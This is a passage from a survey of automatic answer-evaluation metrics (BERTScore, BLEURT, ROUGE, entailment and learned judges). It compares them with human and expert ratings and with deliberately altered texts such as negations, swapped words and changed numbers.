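| MMLU-Pro* | 88.7 | 56.9 | 87.5 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| GPQA* | 68.0 | 65.9 | 82.0 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| TruthfulQA* | 92.5 | 54.5 | 94.8 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| *Answers from a passage* | | | | | |
| HotpotQA | 75.6 | 70.0 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
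| SQuAD 2.0 | 72.3 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| CoQA* | 67.0 | 75.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 88.2 |
| DROP* | 77.0 | 69.3 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 88.2 |
| *Mathematics* | | | | | |
| GSM8K | 94.4 | 71.2 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| MATH | 73.3 | 58.7 | 90.5 | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| ASDiv* | 89.2 | 75.5 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024* | 87.7 | 77.6 | 87.3 | 90.5 | 89.8 |
| AIME 2025* | 91.6 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 92.8 | 92.5 |

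The two Qwen columns use the same model, so comparing them isolates the effect of training. Training raised accuracy from 50.2% to 94.3% on MMLU and from 69.3% to 90.5% on DROP, which was not in the training data. The encoder has about a third as many parameters as this Qwen model and beat it on 12 of the 15 sets. It also roughly matched Gemma, which is more than fifty times its size.

The encoder was least accurate on questions whose answers come from a passage, which are also the most similar to those in earlier studies of short answers. Removing the question from the input also reduced accuracy most on these sets, from 89.2% to 84.2% on average. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on multiple choice and did not fall on mathematics. The choice of threshold made little difference because most scores were far from the middle of the scale. This is a practical advantage over BERTScore and BLEURT,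 for which a threshold of 0.5 can give meaningless results.

An encoder trained only on answers in the prescribed format scored 84.3% on free-form answers from a passage, compared with 91.6% for one trained on free-form answers. Excluding a model family's answers from the training data usually lowered accuracy on that family's answers by about one percentage point or less.

All these figures measure agreement with Nemotron. BERT-as-a-Judge was trained to imitate Nemotron's verdicts, and this gives it an advantage over judges that were not. But human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the labels they checked, which limits this advantage. If people and Nemotron disagree on a share $d$ of the answers, switching to human labels can change each method's accuracy by at most $d$, and the gap between two methods by at most $2d$. On SQuAD 2.0, $d$ was 2.9%, so the encoder's lead of 8.2 points over Gemma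 would shrink to 2.4 points at worst. On HotpotQA, $d$ was 3.3% and the lead only 1.2 points, so human labels could reverse the order. These values of $d$ are uncertain because the annotators checked only about 200 answers per set.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also give a formula for estimating accuracy against human labels. With $A_S$ for accuracy against Nemotron and $\rho$ for the agreement between Nemotron and people,

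$$A_H = (2\rho-1)A_S + 1-\rho.$$

For CoQA, $A_S = 0.882$ and $\rho = 0.968$ give an accuracy of 0.858. The formula assumes that the encoder errs independently of Nemotron's mistakes, which is doubtful for a model trained on Nemotron's labels. If it copied all of those mistakes, its accuracy would be 0.882 − 0.032 = 0.850. The difference is small, so training on Nemotron's labels is a minor weakness for questions like these, with short answers that people can check. The encoder would inherit more errors on questions where Nemotron is less reliable.

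### Entailment as a training target

A metric may not need training on rated answers. In their November 2025 study, Balamurali and Cheng used a DeBERTa model trained on natural language inference. Its training data included 885,242 pairs of texts but no ratings of answers. They put the question before both the candidate and the reference, and used the probability that the candidate text implies the reference text as the score. Like Bulian and colleagues' definition, this score is asymmetric, since a candidate can say more than the reference but not less.

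On their human-labelled answers, this off-the-shelf model was 83.6% accurate, the same as GPT-4o as a judge and slightly ahead of BEM at 82.3%. Adding a check for whether the candidate contains the reference word for word raised accuracy to 84.5%. The paper's abstract gives 89.9%, which does not match its results table. The methods differ more in the correlation between their verdicts and the human labels, which was 0.65 for the inference model, 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for BEM. BEM did best on the SQuAD questions, the source of its training data.

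This suggests that a metric may not have to learn from correctness ratings, but it fits the broader point about training targets. Inference training penalises contradictions, and "seven steps" contradicts "four steps" however similar the words are. The BERTScore in this study also used a DeBERTa model with inference training but was only 48.8% accurate, which suggests that matching embeddings discards much of what such a model has learned. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because the threshold was an untuned 0.5. Balamurali and Cheng also attribute BLEURT's almost identical results to this threshold.

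## Long answers compared with human preferences and ratings

A short factual question usually has one right answer and a few ways to word it, but a question like "What causes traffic?" has many good answers. One might explain how a single braking driver slows everyone behind, while another might discuss road capacity, and the two would share little beyond the topic. A similarity metric then partly measures whether the candidate happens to make the same points as the reference. Raters must also decide which faults are worse, because a paragraph can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but hard to follow. Researchers studying long answers therefore often ask raters which of two answers is better, instead of whether an answer is right.

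### ROUGE and the copied question

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) gave an early warning about ROUGE in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They built a system that led the public ranking on ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They then used ROUGE to score texts that do not answer the question.

| Text scored against the human answers | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
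| An earlier system (RAG) | 16.1 |
| Random answer to a different question | 16.2 |
| An earlier system (BART + DPR) | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The new system | 24.4 |

Copying the question scored higher than two real systems, and the new system scored higher than the human answers. But when volunteers compared the new system's answers with the longest human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. They reported that both answers were often fluent, but one eventually drifted off topic.

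The human answers were at a disadvantage for two reasons unrelated to quality. Reddit users can read earlier answers and may deliberately avoid repeating them, so good answers to the same question may differ. Also, each text's score was its highest against any of the question's references, which numbered about twelve. A human answer had one fewer reference because it could not be compared with itself.

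ROUGE has the same weakness with newer models. Krishnappa and colleagues report an average ROUGE-1 of 0.23 between one model's answers and replies to the same Reddit question, and 0.16 for mismatched pairs.

### Which answer do experts prefer?

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether learned metrics do better. They hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, history and technology. For each of 140 Reddit questions, the experts read two answers, chose the better one and explained why. Each question took them 15 to 30 minutes. In 75 of the pairs, a person wrote one answer and GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) wrote the other. People wrote both answers in the remaining 65.

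On average across the fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time. The figure was 24.4% in history, where the human answers were longest, and 90% in economics and law, though those two fields had ten questions each.

Xu and colleagues added preferences from two earlier projects: the ELI5 study by Krishna and colleagues, and WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. This gave 3,478 comparisons. A metric is correct on a pair if it scores the preferred answer higher, so random guessing is correct half the time. The last column shows how often the preferred answer was the longer one.

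| Comparison | Pairs | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT | BARTScore | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 129 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| WebGPT, human against model | 637 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| WebGPT, two model answers | 1,923 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| ELI5 system, human against model | 419 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| ELI5 system, two model answers | 370 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

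On average, weighted by the number of pairs, BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore each pick the answer people preferred about 53% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer is right 56% of the time. Two experts agreed on 80% of pairs, and WebGPT's raters agreed on 73%.

The sample of expert pairs is too small to show whether BLEURT, at 0.62, is better than BERTScore, at 0.57. Both figures come from 109 pairs, because the history questions had no other answers to use as references. The margin of error is about 0.09 either way, so BERTScore's result is also consistent with guessing.

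Xu and colleagues used BARTScore differently from the other two metrics, giving it the question and the answer but no reference. They group it with metrics that estimate how probable the question is given the answer. An answer can score well this way merely by staying on topic, so the 0.60 doesn't show how well BARTScore measures similarity to a reference.

The length rule is crude and fails on some sets, but a metric that does no better than a word count has not been shown to judge the content of a long answer. Even a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on about 9,000 WebGPT preference comparisons reached only 0.69 on the expert pairs, one point above the length rule.

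### How a metric can do worse than guessing

On the 419 pairs that compared a human answer with one from the ELI5 system, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT all scored below 0.50, the level expected by chance. BERTScore's 0.46 could be due to random variation, but BLEURT's 0.42 is too low to explain that way with so many pairs.

A score below chance need not mean that a metric judges quality backwards. In these pairs, raters preferred the human answer 81% of the time. Suppose a metric gives the human answer the higher score in a share $h$ of the pairs, and that its choices are otherwise unrelated to the raters'. Its accuracy is then

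$$A = 0.81h + 0.19(1-h).$$

BLEURT's accuracy of 0.42 corresponds to $h = 0.37$, and BERTScore's 0.46 to $h = 0.44$. A moderate leaning towards the model's answers is enough to produce these accuracies.

Length could cause this leaning. The human answers in this collection averaged 300 words and the model's 182. If each word of a 50-word answer has a best-match similarity of 0.95 with the reference, and the reference's words match the answer equally well, BERTScore's F1 is 0.95. If the answer then gains 50 words of true, useful detail that the reference lacks, with best matches of 0.80, recall stays at 0.95 but precision drops to 0.875. This lowers F1 to 0.91, even though the added detail makes the answer better.

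Style is another likely cause. The ELI5 system learned from Reddit answers and tends to produce typical ones, while people add jokes, personal stories and unusual comparisons. Choosing the more predictable answer, as measured by the language model GPT-2, matched the raters on only 28% of these pairs. The two handicaps in the ROUGE test may also have lowered the human answers' scores here. BARTScore and two other metrics that compare the answer with the question scored between 0.58 and 0.63 on the same pairs, which suggests that the references caused the problem. Input limits explain little, since Xu and colleagues had to cut off text in less than 5% of the comparisons.

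### Factuality and coherence

Some raters in the two earlier projects also judged which answer was more coherent and which was more factual. The last column of the table shows how often they chose the human answer.

| Quality and comparison | Pairs | BERTScore | BLEURT | BARTScore | Longer answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, WebGPT, human against model | 496 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
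| Coherence, ELI5 system, human against model | 164 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Coherence, ELI5 system, two model answers | 194 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | – |
| Factuality, WebGPT, human against model | 149 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Factuality, ELI5 system, human against model | 151 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Factuality, ELI5 system, two model answers | 169 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 | – |

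BERTScore's best result, 0.69, is for comparing the coherence of two answers by the ELI5 system. Raters were told to count repetition as incoherence, and this system often repeated itself. Repeated sentences lower precision if they match the reference poorly, which may be why BERTScore did well.

The factuality results come closest to measuring correctness, and the metrics did poorly on them. In the row with 0.39 and 0.33, raters found the human answer more factual in 95% of pairs, so the scores mostly show whether a metric favours human writing. The WebGPT row is a fairer test because neither side usually won, and BERTScore and BLEURT performed at chance on it. QAFactEval, which generates questions from the answer and checks them against source documents, reached 0.69. For WebGPT, however, "factual" meant that the retrieved documents supported the answer, and those documents could be wrong.

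### Closed and open questions

Most of the answers in these comparisons predate today's chat models. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected answers from seven language models to questions from three datasets. People rated 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness. The table shows Spearman correlations with these ratings.

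| Dataset | Kind of question | Rated answers | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval | Factual, from Wikipedia pages | 350 | 0.558 | 0.555 |
| ASQA | Factual but ambiguous | 343 | 0.114 | 0.162 |
| ANTIQUE | Open-ended, from Yahoo! Answers | 1,386 | −0.079 | −0.244 |

The paper labels the negative figure for ANTIQUE an average, but it is lower than the correlation for any single model. Those correlations range from −0.098 to 0.259, and their mean is 0.02. The figure is most likely a correlation over the pooled answers of all seven models.

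Pooling answers from different models can turn a positive correlation negative. Suppose one model writes short answers with human ratings of 2 and 3 and BERTScores of 0.88 and 0.89, while another writes longer answers with ratings of 4 and 5 and BERTScores of 0.84 and 0.85. The better answer gets the higher score within each model, but the Spearman correlation across all four answers is −0.6. The study's data fit this pattern, since BERTScore fell as answers grew longer while ratings on ANTIQUE tended to rise. If this pattern holds, BERTScore would be nearly useless for comparing two answers by the same model on ANTIQUE, and misleading for comparing models.

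Xian and colleagues attribute the difference between WikiEval and ANTIQUE to closed and open questions. A Wikipedia question has a definite answer, which the reference contains, whereas a request for advice can have good answers that are not in the reference. This explanation fits ASQA less well, because its questions are also factual. They can be read in more than one way, and a good answer gives the right fact for each reading. Checking whether those short facts appear anywhere in the answer gave a correlation of 0.414, far above BERTScore's. BERTScore averages over the whole paragraph, and the facts are only a few words of it.

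BERTScore therefore seems to work well only when the reference covers most of what a good answer would say and the answer's quality does not depend on a few words. WikiEval comes closest to meeting both conditions, but ROUGE-L did equally well on it, so embeddings gave no advantage even there.

### Expert raters in medicine, law and science

Specialist questions are a harder test because a small error can make a long answer useless or dangerous. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of expert ratings in medicine, covering answers about skin conditions, wounds and general health in English and Chinese. In the table below, the English figures use ratings of overall quality, and the Chinese ones use ratings of factual consistency with the reference answers.

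In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) had legal experts score the correctness of answers about contracts. *BenGER* (2026) compares metrics with blind human grades for solutions to German legal cases. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares metrics with experts' scores for instructions on making materials. The table gives Pearson correlations for single answers.

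| Answers | ROUGE | BERTScore | BLEURT | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, English | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.35 | – |
| Dermatology, Chinese | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.31 | – |
| Wound care, English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | – |
| Wound care, Chinese | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.19 | – |
| Consumer health, English | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.08 | – |
| Online consultations, Chinese | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.32 | – |
| Contracts, public dataset | 0.17 | 0.13 | – | 0.20 |
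| Contracts, company dataset | 0.13 | 0.16 | – | 0.07 |
| German legal cases | 0.68 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Materials synthesis | 0.06 | −0.30 | – | – |

In medicine, BERTScore beats ROUGE-L on all six sets, but its correlations stay between 0.13 and 0.41. BLEURT performs similarly except on consumer health, where it almost fails. One reason may be that those answers tend to be long, while BLEURT-20 is limited to 512 word pieces for both texts together. In most of these studies, language-model judges agreed with the experts more closely.

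The two extreme results rest on very few answers. The German figure of 0.59 comes from 15 model-written solutions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.85. The p-value of 0.19 for materials synthesis implies about 20 rated items, so the negative correlation may be due to chance. The low correlations for contracts are also weak evidence, because typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, which leaves little variation for any metric to track.

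*Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation for Health Documents* (2025) reports a more favourable result, with a significant positive association between BERTScore and human scores (p = 0.001). The association is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be too weak for BERTScore to be used for grading.

Yim and colleagues also repeated the comparison in which ROUGE had performed poorly. They held out one doctor's answer about a wound and scored it against two other doctors' answers, then scored GPT-4o's answer against all three. In English, BERTScore was 0.663 for the doctor and 0.664 for GPT-4o, whereas experts gave them 0.975 and 0.863. In Chinese, experts gave the doctor 0.975 and GPT-4o 0.661, but BERTScore again rated GPT-4o slightly higher. GPT-4o had the advantage of an extra reference, but a metric that tracked the experts' judgement should still have scored the doctor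 higher.

Averages over many answers are more informative, though not always reliable. In *BanTMedQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on health questions from Bangladeshi Facebook groups, using references written by doctors. On the standard Bangla questions, Gemma-4-E4B had the highest BERTScore, but physicians ranked it third. They preferred Gemini-3-Flash, which came sixth on BERTScore. The Pearson correlation between the two measures across the eight models is still 0.89, mostly because one model failed almost completely on both. Without that model, the correlation is 0.55.

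*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 737 questions. The models' average BERTScores all lay between 0.699 and 0.717, while their correctness scores, which two language models assigned by comparing answers with expert-written references, ranged from 0.309 to 0.451. The published averages for the two measures have a Pearson correlation of 0.73, and GPT-5.4 comes first on both. Manrique and colleagues conclude that BERTScore barely distinguishes the models, but the narrow range is a property of its scale, and with 737 answers per model even small differences can be meaningful. The correctness scores are not human ratings, although blind expert scoring of a sample closely reproduced the ranking. BERTScore could rank these models roughly but could not identify which answers were wrong.

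### Is overall preference a fair target?

A possible defence of the metrics is that overall preference is too unstable for any metric to predict well. Xu and colleagues give evidence for this. Two physicists disagreed over an answer that compared sound from a loudspeaker to ocean waves. One rejected it because the two kinds of wave move differently, and the other preferred it because the comparison was easy to picture. Two economists disagreed over answers about road tolls because one answer covered more uses of the money. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history.

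The choice of raters also matters. Xu and colleagues read 50 explanations from their experts and 50 from WebGPT's crowd workers. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. The crowd workers cared more about brevity and specific detail. The same metric scores could therefore agree more with one group than the other.

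But noisy preferences explain only part of the failure. Suppose each pair has a truly better answer and each expert independently picks it with probability $q$. Two experts then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Their agreement of 0.80 gives $q = 0.89$, so a perfect metric would match a single expert's choice 89% of the time. Correcting for the experts' errors raises BLEURT's accuracy only from 0.62 to about 0.65. If there is no truly better answer because experts value different things, the benchmark is their agreement of 0.80, and BLEURT is still far below it.

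Raters can agree more often when the question is narrower. Enguehard and colleagues found that two legal experts gave the same correctness score on 77% of answers but the same relevance score on only 53%. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, physicians who rated correctness against a reference had a weighted kappa of 0.76. If unstable preferences were the main problem, the metrics should do clearly better when raters judge factuality or correctness alone, but they did not on WebGPT's factuality pairs. For the contract answers, BERTScore's correlation with correctness was 0.16 on the company dataset and 0.13 on the public one, compared with 0.17 and 0.06 for relevance.

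## Tests with deliberately altered texts

To find out what causes a metric's mistakes, researchers take a good text, change it in one known way, and check whether the score falls as much as it should. For example, if inserting "not" reverses the meaning of an answer but barely changes its score, the metric is insensitive to negation. Low agreement with human raters shows that a metric makes mistakes but does not identify the cause, because a long answer with a poor score may differ from the reference in length, style, choice of facts and accuracy all at once.

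Outliers can also distort a correlation. *Evaluating the Examiner* (Vallejo, Baldwin and Frermann) tested QuestEval, a metric that generates questions from one text and checks whether the other text answers them. Removing 20 of 1,225 pairs of news articles lowered QuestEval's Pearson correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.33 to 0.11.

Altered texts don't show how often an error occurs in real answers. If a metric accepts every answer with a wrong number, this lowers its accuracy by one percentage point when 1 answer in 100 has such an error, and by 20 points when 20 in 100 do. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a metric is good. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, found that BLEU passed all their translation tests, although it usually agrees less with raters than the newer metrics do.

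### Swapped words

Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they introduced BERTScore. They used pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether the two questions mean the same thing, and a harder set called PAWS, whose creators swapped words within sentences. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". A good metric should score paraphrases higher than pairs like this one.

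The test uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of paraphrases that score above it against the share of non-paraphrases that do. The area equals the probability that a random paraphrase scores higher than a random non-paraphrase, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison of SQuArE and BEM used the same measure.

| Metric | Ordinary pairs | Swapped pairs |
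|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.737 | 0.402 |
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| CharacTER | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore F1, XLNet-large | 0.744 | 0.596 |
| BERTScore F1, RoBERTa-large | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore F1, BERT-large | 0.756 | 0.707 |

BERTScore with its usual model, RoBERTa-large, fell from 0.761 to 0.685, while BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527, close to chance. BERTScore is clearly better here, but at 0.685 it still scores a non-paraphrase above a paraphrase almost one time in three. BLEU-1 did worse than chance, probably because it ignores word order. It gives a sentence with swapped words a perfect score and lowers the score of a paraphrase that changes a word.

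A metric can be sensitive to word order without using a language model. CharacTER, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other, scored 0.650, higher than BERTScore with XLNet-large. The set has only 667 pairs, so the small gap between BERT and RoBERTa may be due to chance.

### Cut, copied and repeated texts

He et al. tested a much wider range of changes. They scored one human-written text against others to set a baseline, then damaged that text and scored it again. A metric failed if the damaged texts did not score lower than the originals on average, or if the score stopped falling as the damage increased. The translation data included 1,000 German sentences with two English translations each. For summaries, they used 100 news articles, scoring one human summary of each against ten others.

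The metrics passed most of the tests. The most surprising failure was with truncation, or cutting words off the end of a text. Truncating summaries did not reliably lower BERTScore's precision or F1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, or any version of BARTScore except recall. He et al. found that BERTScore's precision rose as they cut more text, which cancelled out the fall in recall. They suspect that different summaries of the same article begin alike and diverge later.

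Suppose the first half of a summary matches the references with an average similarity of 0.92 and the second half with 0.84. Deleting the second half raises precision from 0.88 to 0.92. If recall drops from 0.88 to 0.84, F1 falls only from 0.880 to 0.878. Long answers to the same question may also start alike, so an answer that stops before an important qualification could keep most of its score. All the metrics passed on single translated sentences, probably because the two human translations were so similar that missing words stood out.

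He et al. recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight. But copying the source text can raise recall. When they submitted the whole news article as its own summary, BERTScore's recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177, so F1 correctly fell too, from 0.223 to 0.065.

BARTScore's source-to-candidate version rose from −1.376 to −0.368 in the same test, since BART can easily predict a text it has just read. Even BARTScore's F score rose slightly, from −2.984 to −2.928. Summing the log probabilities instead of averaging them would penalise the copied article, but it would also favour summaries that are too short. A simpler remedy is to check the candidate's length and how much of it matches the source. The same check would be needed for a question-answering system that pastes in the retrieved passage.

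BARTScore also gave higher scores to repetitive text when He and colleagues added up to 30 copies of each text's last four tokens. On translations, the F score of the version trained on news summaries rose from −2.168 to −1.652. A phrase becomes easy to predict once it has occurred several times, so each further copy raises the average score per token. BLEURT fell from 0.716 to 0.666 after ten copies but rose to 0.689 after thirty, so it scored the more repetitive of the two altered texts higher. Counting repeated four-word sequences separately detects this repetition.

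Switching sentences within a summary did not lower the recall score from BARTScore's paraphrase version. BARTScore's recall also failed several tests that removed prepositions and other common words, so it is a poor measure of fluency.

UniEval, a related metric for summaries, uses a language model to answer questions such as whether a summary is coherent, and bases its score on the probability of the answer "yes". A text containing only the claim that it was coherent, consistent and relevant scored 0.905, higher than the 0.864 for real summaries. ROUGE-L gave this text a score of 0.126, compared with 0.286 for real summaries. He et al. therefore suggest combining metrics with different weaknesses.

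They do not list negated sentences or switched names among the failures. But a metric passes their tests if its average score falls by any amount, so it can pass the negation test and still score a negated answer well above any reasonable threshold.

### When the wrong text is a near-copy

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) set BERTScore the harder task of scoring a correct text above a faulty one. Many of the faulty texts came from real translation systems. In one dataset, each German sentence has a faulty machine translation, a corrected version of that translation, and an independent human translation. Either correct translation can serve as the reference, and the other should then score higher than the faulty one.

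With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore was correct in 97% to 100% of cases for every type of error. With the corrected version as the reference, its accuracy was 72.7% for untranslated words but between 44% and 50% for the other six error types, no better than guessing. BLEU's accuracy was below 13% for every type.

Only the reference changed. The faulty translation is almost identical to its own corrected version, while the independent translation has the same meaning but different wording. In the hypothesis-test question, likewise, the seven-step answer nearly copies the reference, while the correct answer, "Four", does not.

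On a second dataset, which covers particular linguistic difficulties, BERTScore was 75.5% accurate and BLEU 36.2%. In 71% of these cases, the correct translation had to score higher than two faulty ones, so guessing would be right about 38% of the time, and BLEU did about as well as chance. BERTScore was right in all the cases about ambiguous words but in only 42.9% of those about function words. For the reference "You're crazy, aren't you?", a correct alternative is "You're crazy, right?" and a faulty one is "You're crazy, are not you?". Some categories are very small, and 42.9% could mean three cases out of seven.

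Hanna and Bojar also used essays by learners of English, from which they could remove a chosen number of errors. Sentences with one error averaged 0.841 and their fully corrected versions 0.850. With five errors, the averages were 0.812 and 0.821. The gap was 0.009 in both cases and largest, at 0.019, with three errors. Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore ranks sentences by how many errors they contain, but the corrected versions' scores fall too, so much of the decline must come from the sentences themselves. People correct very faulty sentences in more varied ways, which lowers the scores.

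In the first dataset, pairs of correct translations of the same German sentence had an average BERTScore of 0.587, far below a learner's sentence with five errors (all these scores are rescaled). Shared wording evidently raises the score more than these errors lower it. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) also finds BERT-based metrics particularly sensitive to shared words, using linear regression to explain scores by syntax, meaning, word forms and shared words. This sensitivity makes them vulnerable to some of the same tricks as BLEU.

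### Negation, numbers and names

A single letter can make a factual answer wrong. Vu and Moschitti give the example of asking who was the 43rd president of the United States. "George W. Bush" is correct, and "George H. W. Bush", his father, is wrong. With "George W. Bush" as the reference, the wrong answer has a token F1 of 0.86, because it contains all three words of the reference and only one extra. "The younger Bush", which is also correct, scores 0.40.

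BERTScore probably has the same problem. Every piece of the reference also appears in the wrong answer, so recall stays high and only precision can fall because of the extra initial. If we again assume illustrative similarities, 0.97 for the shared pieces and 0.88 for the best match to "H.", F1 is 0.96.

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, report how strongly several metrics react to such edits, using an existing benchmark of altered translations. Sensitivity is a ratio that increases with the drop in score. BLEURT-20 has a sensitivity of 0.81 to an entirely unrelated translation, 0.20 to a replaced name, 0.15 to an added or removed negation, 0.09 to a word replaced with its opposite, and 0.05 to a replaced number, which is about 6% of the figure for an unrelated translation.

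The benchmark's creators had found BERTScore the most sensitive of their metrics to negations and opposites, but its sensitivity was only 0.21 for negations and 0.15 for opposites. In another example from Anschütz and colleagues, BLEURT-20 gave 0.67 to a sentence that both paraphrased and negated the reference.

He et al. used a program to search for word changes that would not lower a text's BERTScore. The changes it found often involved articles, pronouns or numbers. In one translation, changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. However, when they tried to turn these changes into general rules, the rules did not work across the whole dataset. The search therefore shows that BERTScore can miss a changed number, but not that it usually does.

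### Why one wrong word counts for so little

Words that fit the same contexts, such as "four" and "seven", get similar embeddings. These include many opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". Hanna and Bojar list earlier findings that BERT represents numbers imprecisely, handles names unreliably, and often makes the same prediction when its input is shuffled.

Negation causes a related problem. Anschütz and colleagues describe an experiment in which BERT completed sentences such as "A trout is a ___". It predicted the right category, and made the same prediction when the sentence said "is not a". If "not" affects the model's predictions so little, it may also barely change the embeddings of the surrounding words.

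Averaging then shrinks whatever difference remains. Suppose a correct word has a best-match similarity of 0.98 and a wrong one 0.90. In an answer of $n$ words, one wrong word lowers the average by $0.08/n$, while two harmless synonyms with similarities of 0.93 lower it by $0.10/n$. A correct answer with two synonyms therefore scores below a copy of the reference with one wrong number, whatever the length.

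Longer answers also leave more room for harmless differences. Let $\sigma$ be the typical variation in a word's best match between one correct wording and another. If the words vary independently, the average varies by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks more slowly than the effect of the wrong word. With normally distributed variation, the probability that a correct answer outscores one with a single wrong word is

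$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses $d = 0.08$ and $\sigma = 0.04$.

| Words in the answer | Fall in the score | Chance that the correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0800 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.0200 | 76% |
| 16 | 0.0050 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 56% |

At 100 words, the metric is barely better than guessing, even though the error is the same. The true decline may be steeper, because style affects many words at once and this shared variation does not average out. Giving the decisive word more weight, as KPQA does, counteracts the dilution. If that word carries half the total weight, an error in it lowers the score by 0.04 at any length.

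Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, however. BLEURT does not average over words, and it is also insensitive to numbers.

### Training on entailment and contrasting pairs

The easiest fix would be to choose a better model or layer for BERTScore. Vallejo and colleagues cite work in which BERTScore, with a suitable model and layer, did better than QuestEval on every aspect of summary quality, including factuality. However, Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022) warn in *Layer or Representation Space* that the standard benchmarks mostly resemble the text used to train the embeddings. The layer whose scores agree best with raters on such clean, familiar text may not be the most robust for noisy or unusual answers.

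Zhang and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they ran BERTScore on a version of RoBERTa-large that had also been trained to judge entailment. Its AUC on swapped pairs was 0.770, compared with 0.685 for the standard model. Swapping no longer lowered the AUC, which was 0.766 on ordinary pairs, but a random non-paraphrase still outscored a paraphrase 23% of the time. Training on paraphrases, by contrast, lowered the smaller BERT model's AUC on swapped pairs from 0.654 to 0.614.

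A metric can also use a model's judgement of whether one text entails the other, instead of matching embeddings. *MENLI* (Chen, 2022) argues that BERT-based metrics are easy to fool partly because they measure similarity, and reports that entailment-based metrics resist altered texts much better. On standard benchmarks, entailment-based metrics beat existing metrics for summaries but not the best ones for translation, perhaps because translation raters also care about fluency and small differences in meaning, which an entailment judgement can miss. This matters less for grading short answers, where Balamurali and Cheng's entailment metric matched GPT-4o.

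The most direct fix is to train on pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. A BERT classifier trained on ordinary Quora pairs had an AUC of 0.963 on test pairs of the same kind but only 0.351 on swapped pairs, so it usually scored the non-paraphrases higher. Adding swapped pairs to its training data raised its AUC on them to 0.831. The classifier had evidently learned to rely on shared words, and the counterexamples mostly corrected this.

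Anschütz and colleagues did the same for negation. They collected 68,780 sentence pairs and gave the half that were negations a target score of 0 and the half that were paraphrases a target score of 1. To keep the metric sensitive to other errors, they mixed in 9,264 rated translations. They fine-tuned BLEURT's tiny test checkpoint on most of this data to produce NegBLEURT. They also trained MPNet, a model that turns each sentence into a single embedding, and compared sentences by cosine similarity. The table shows the sensitivities on the benchmark of altered translations.

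| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | MPNet after negation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
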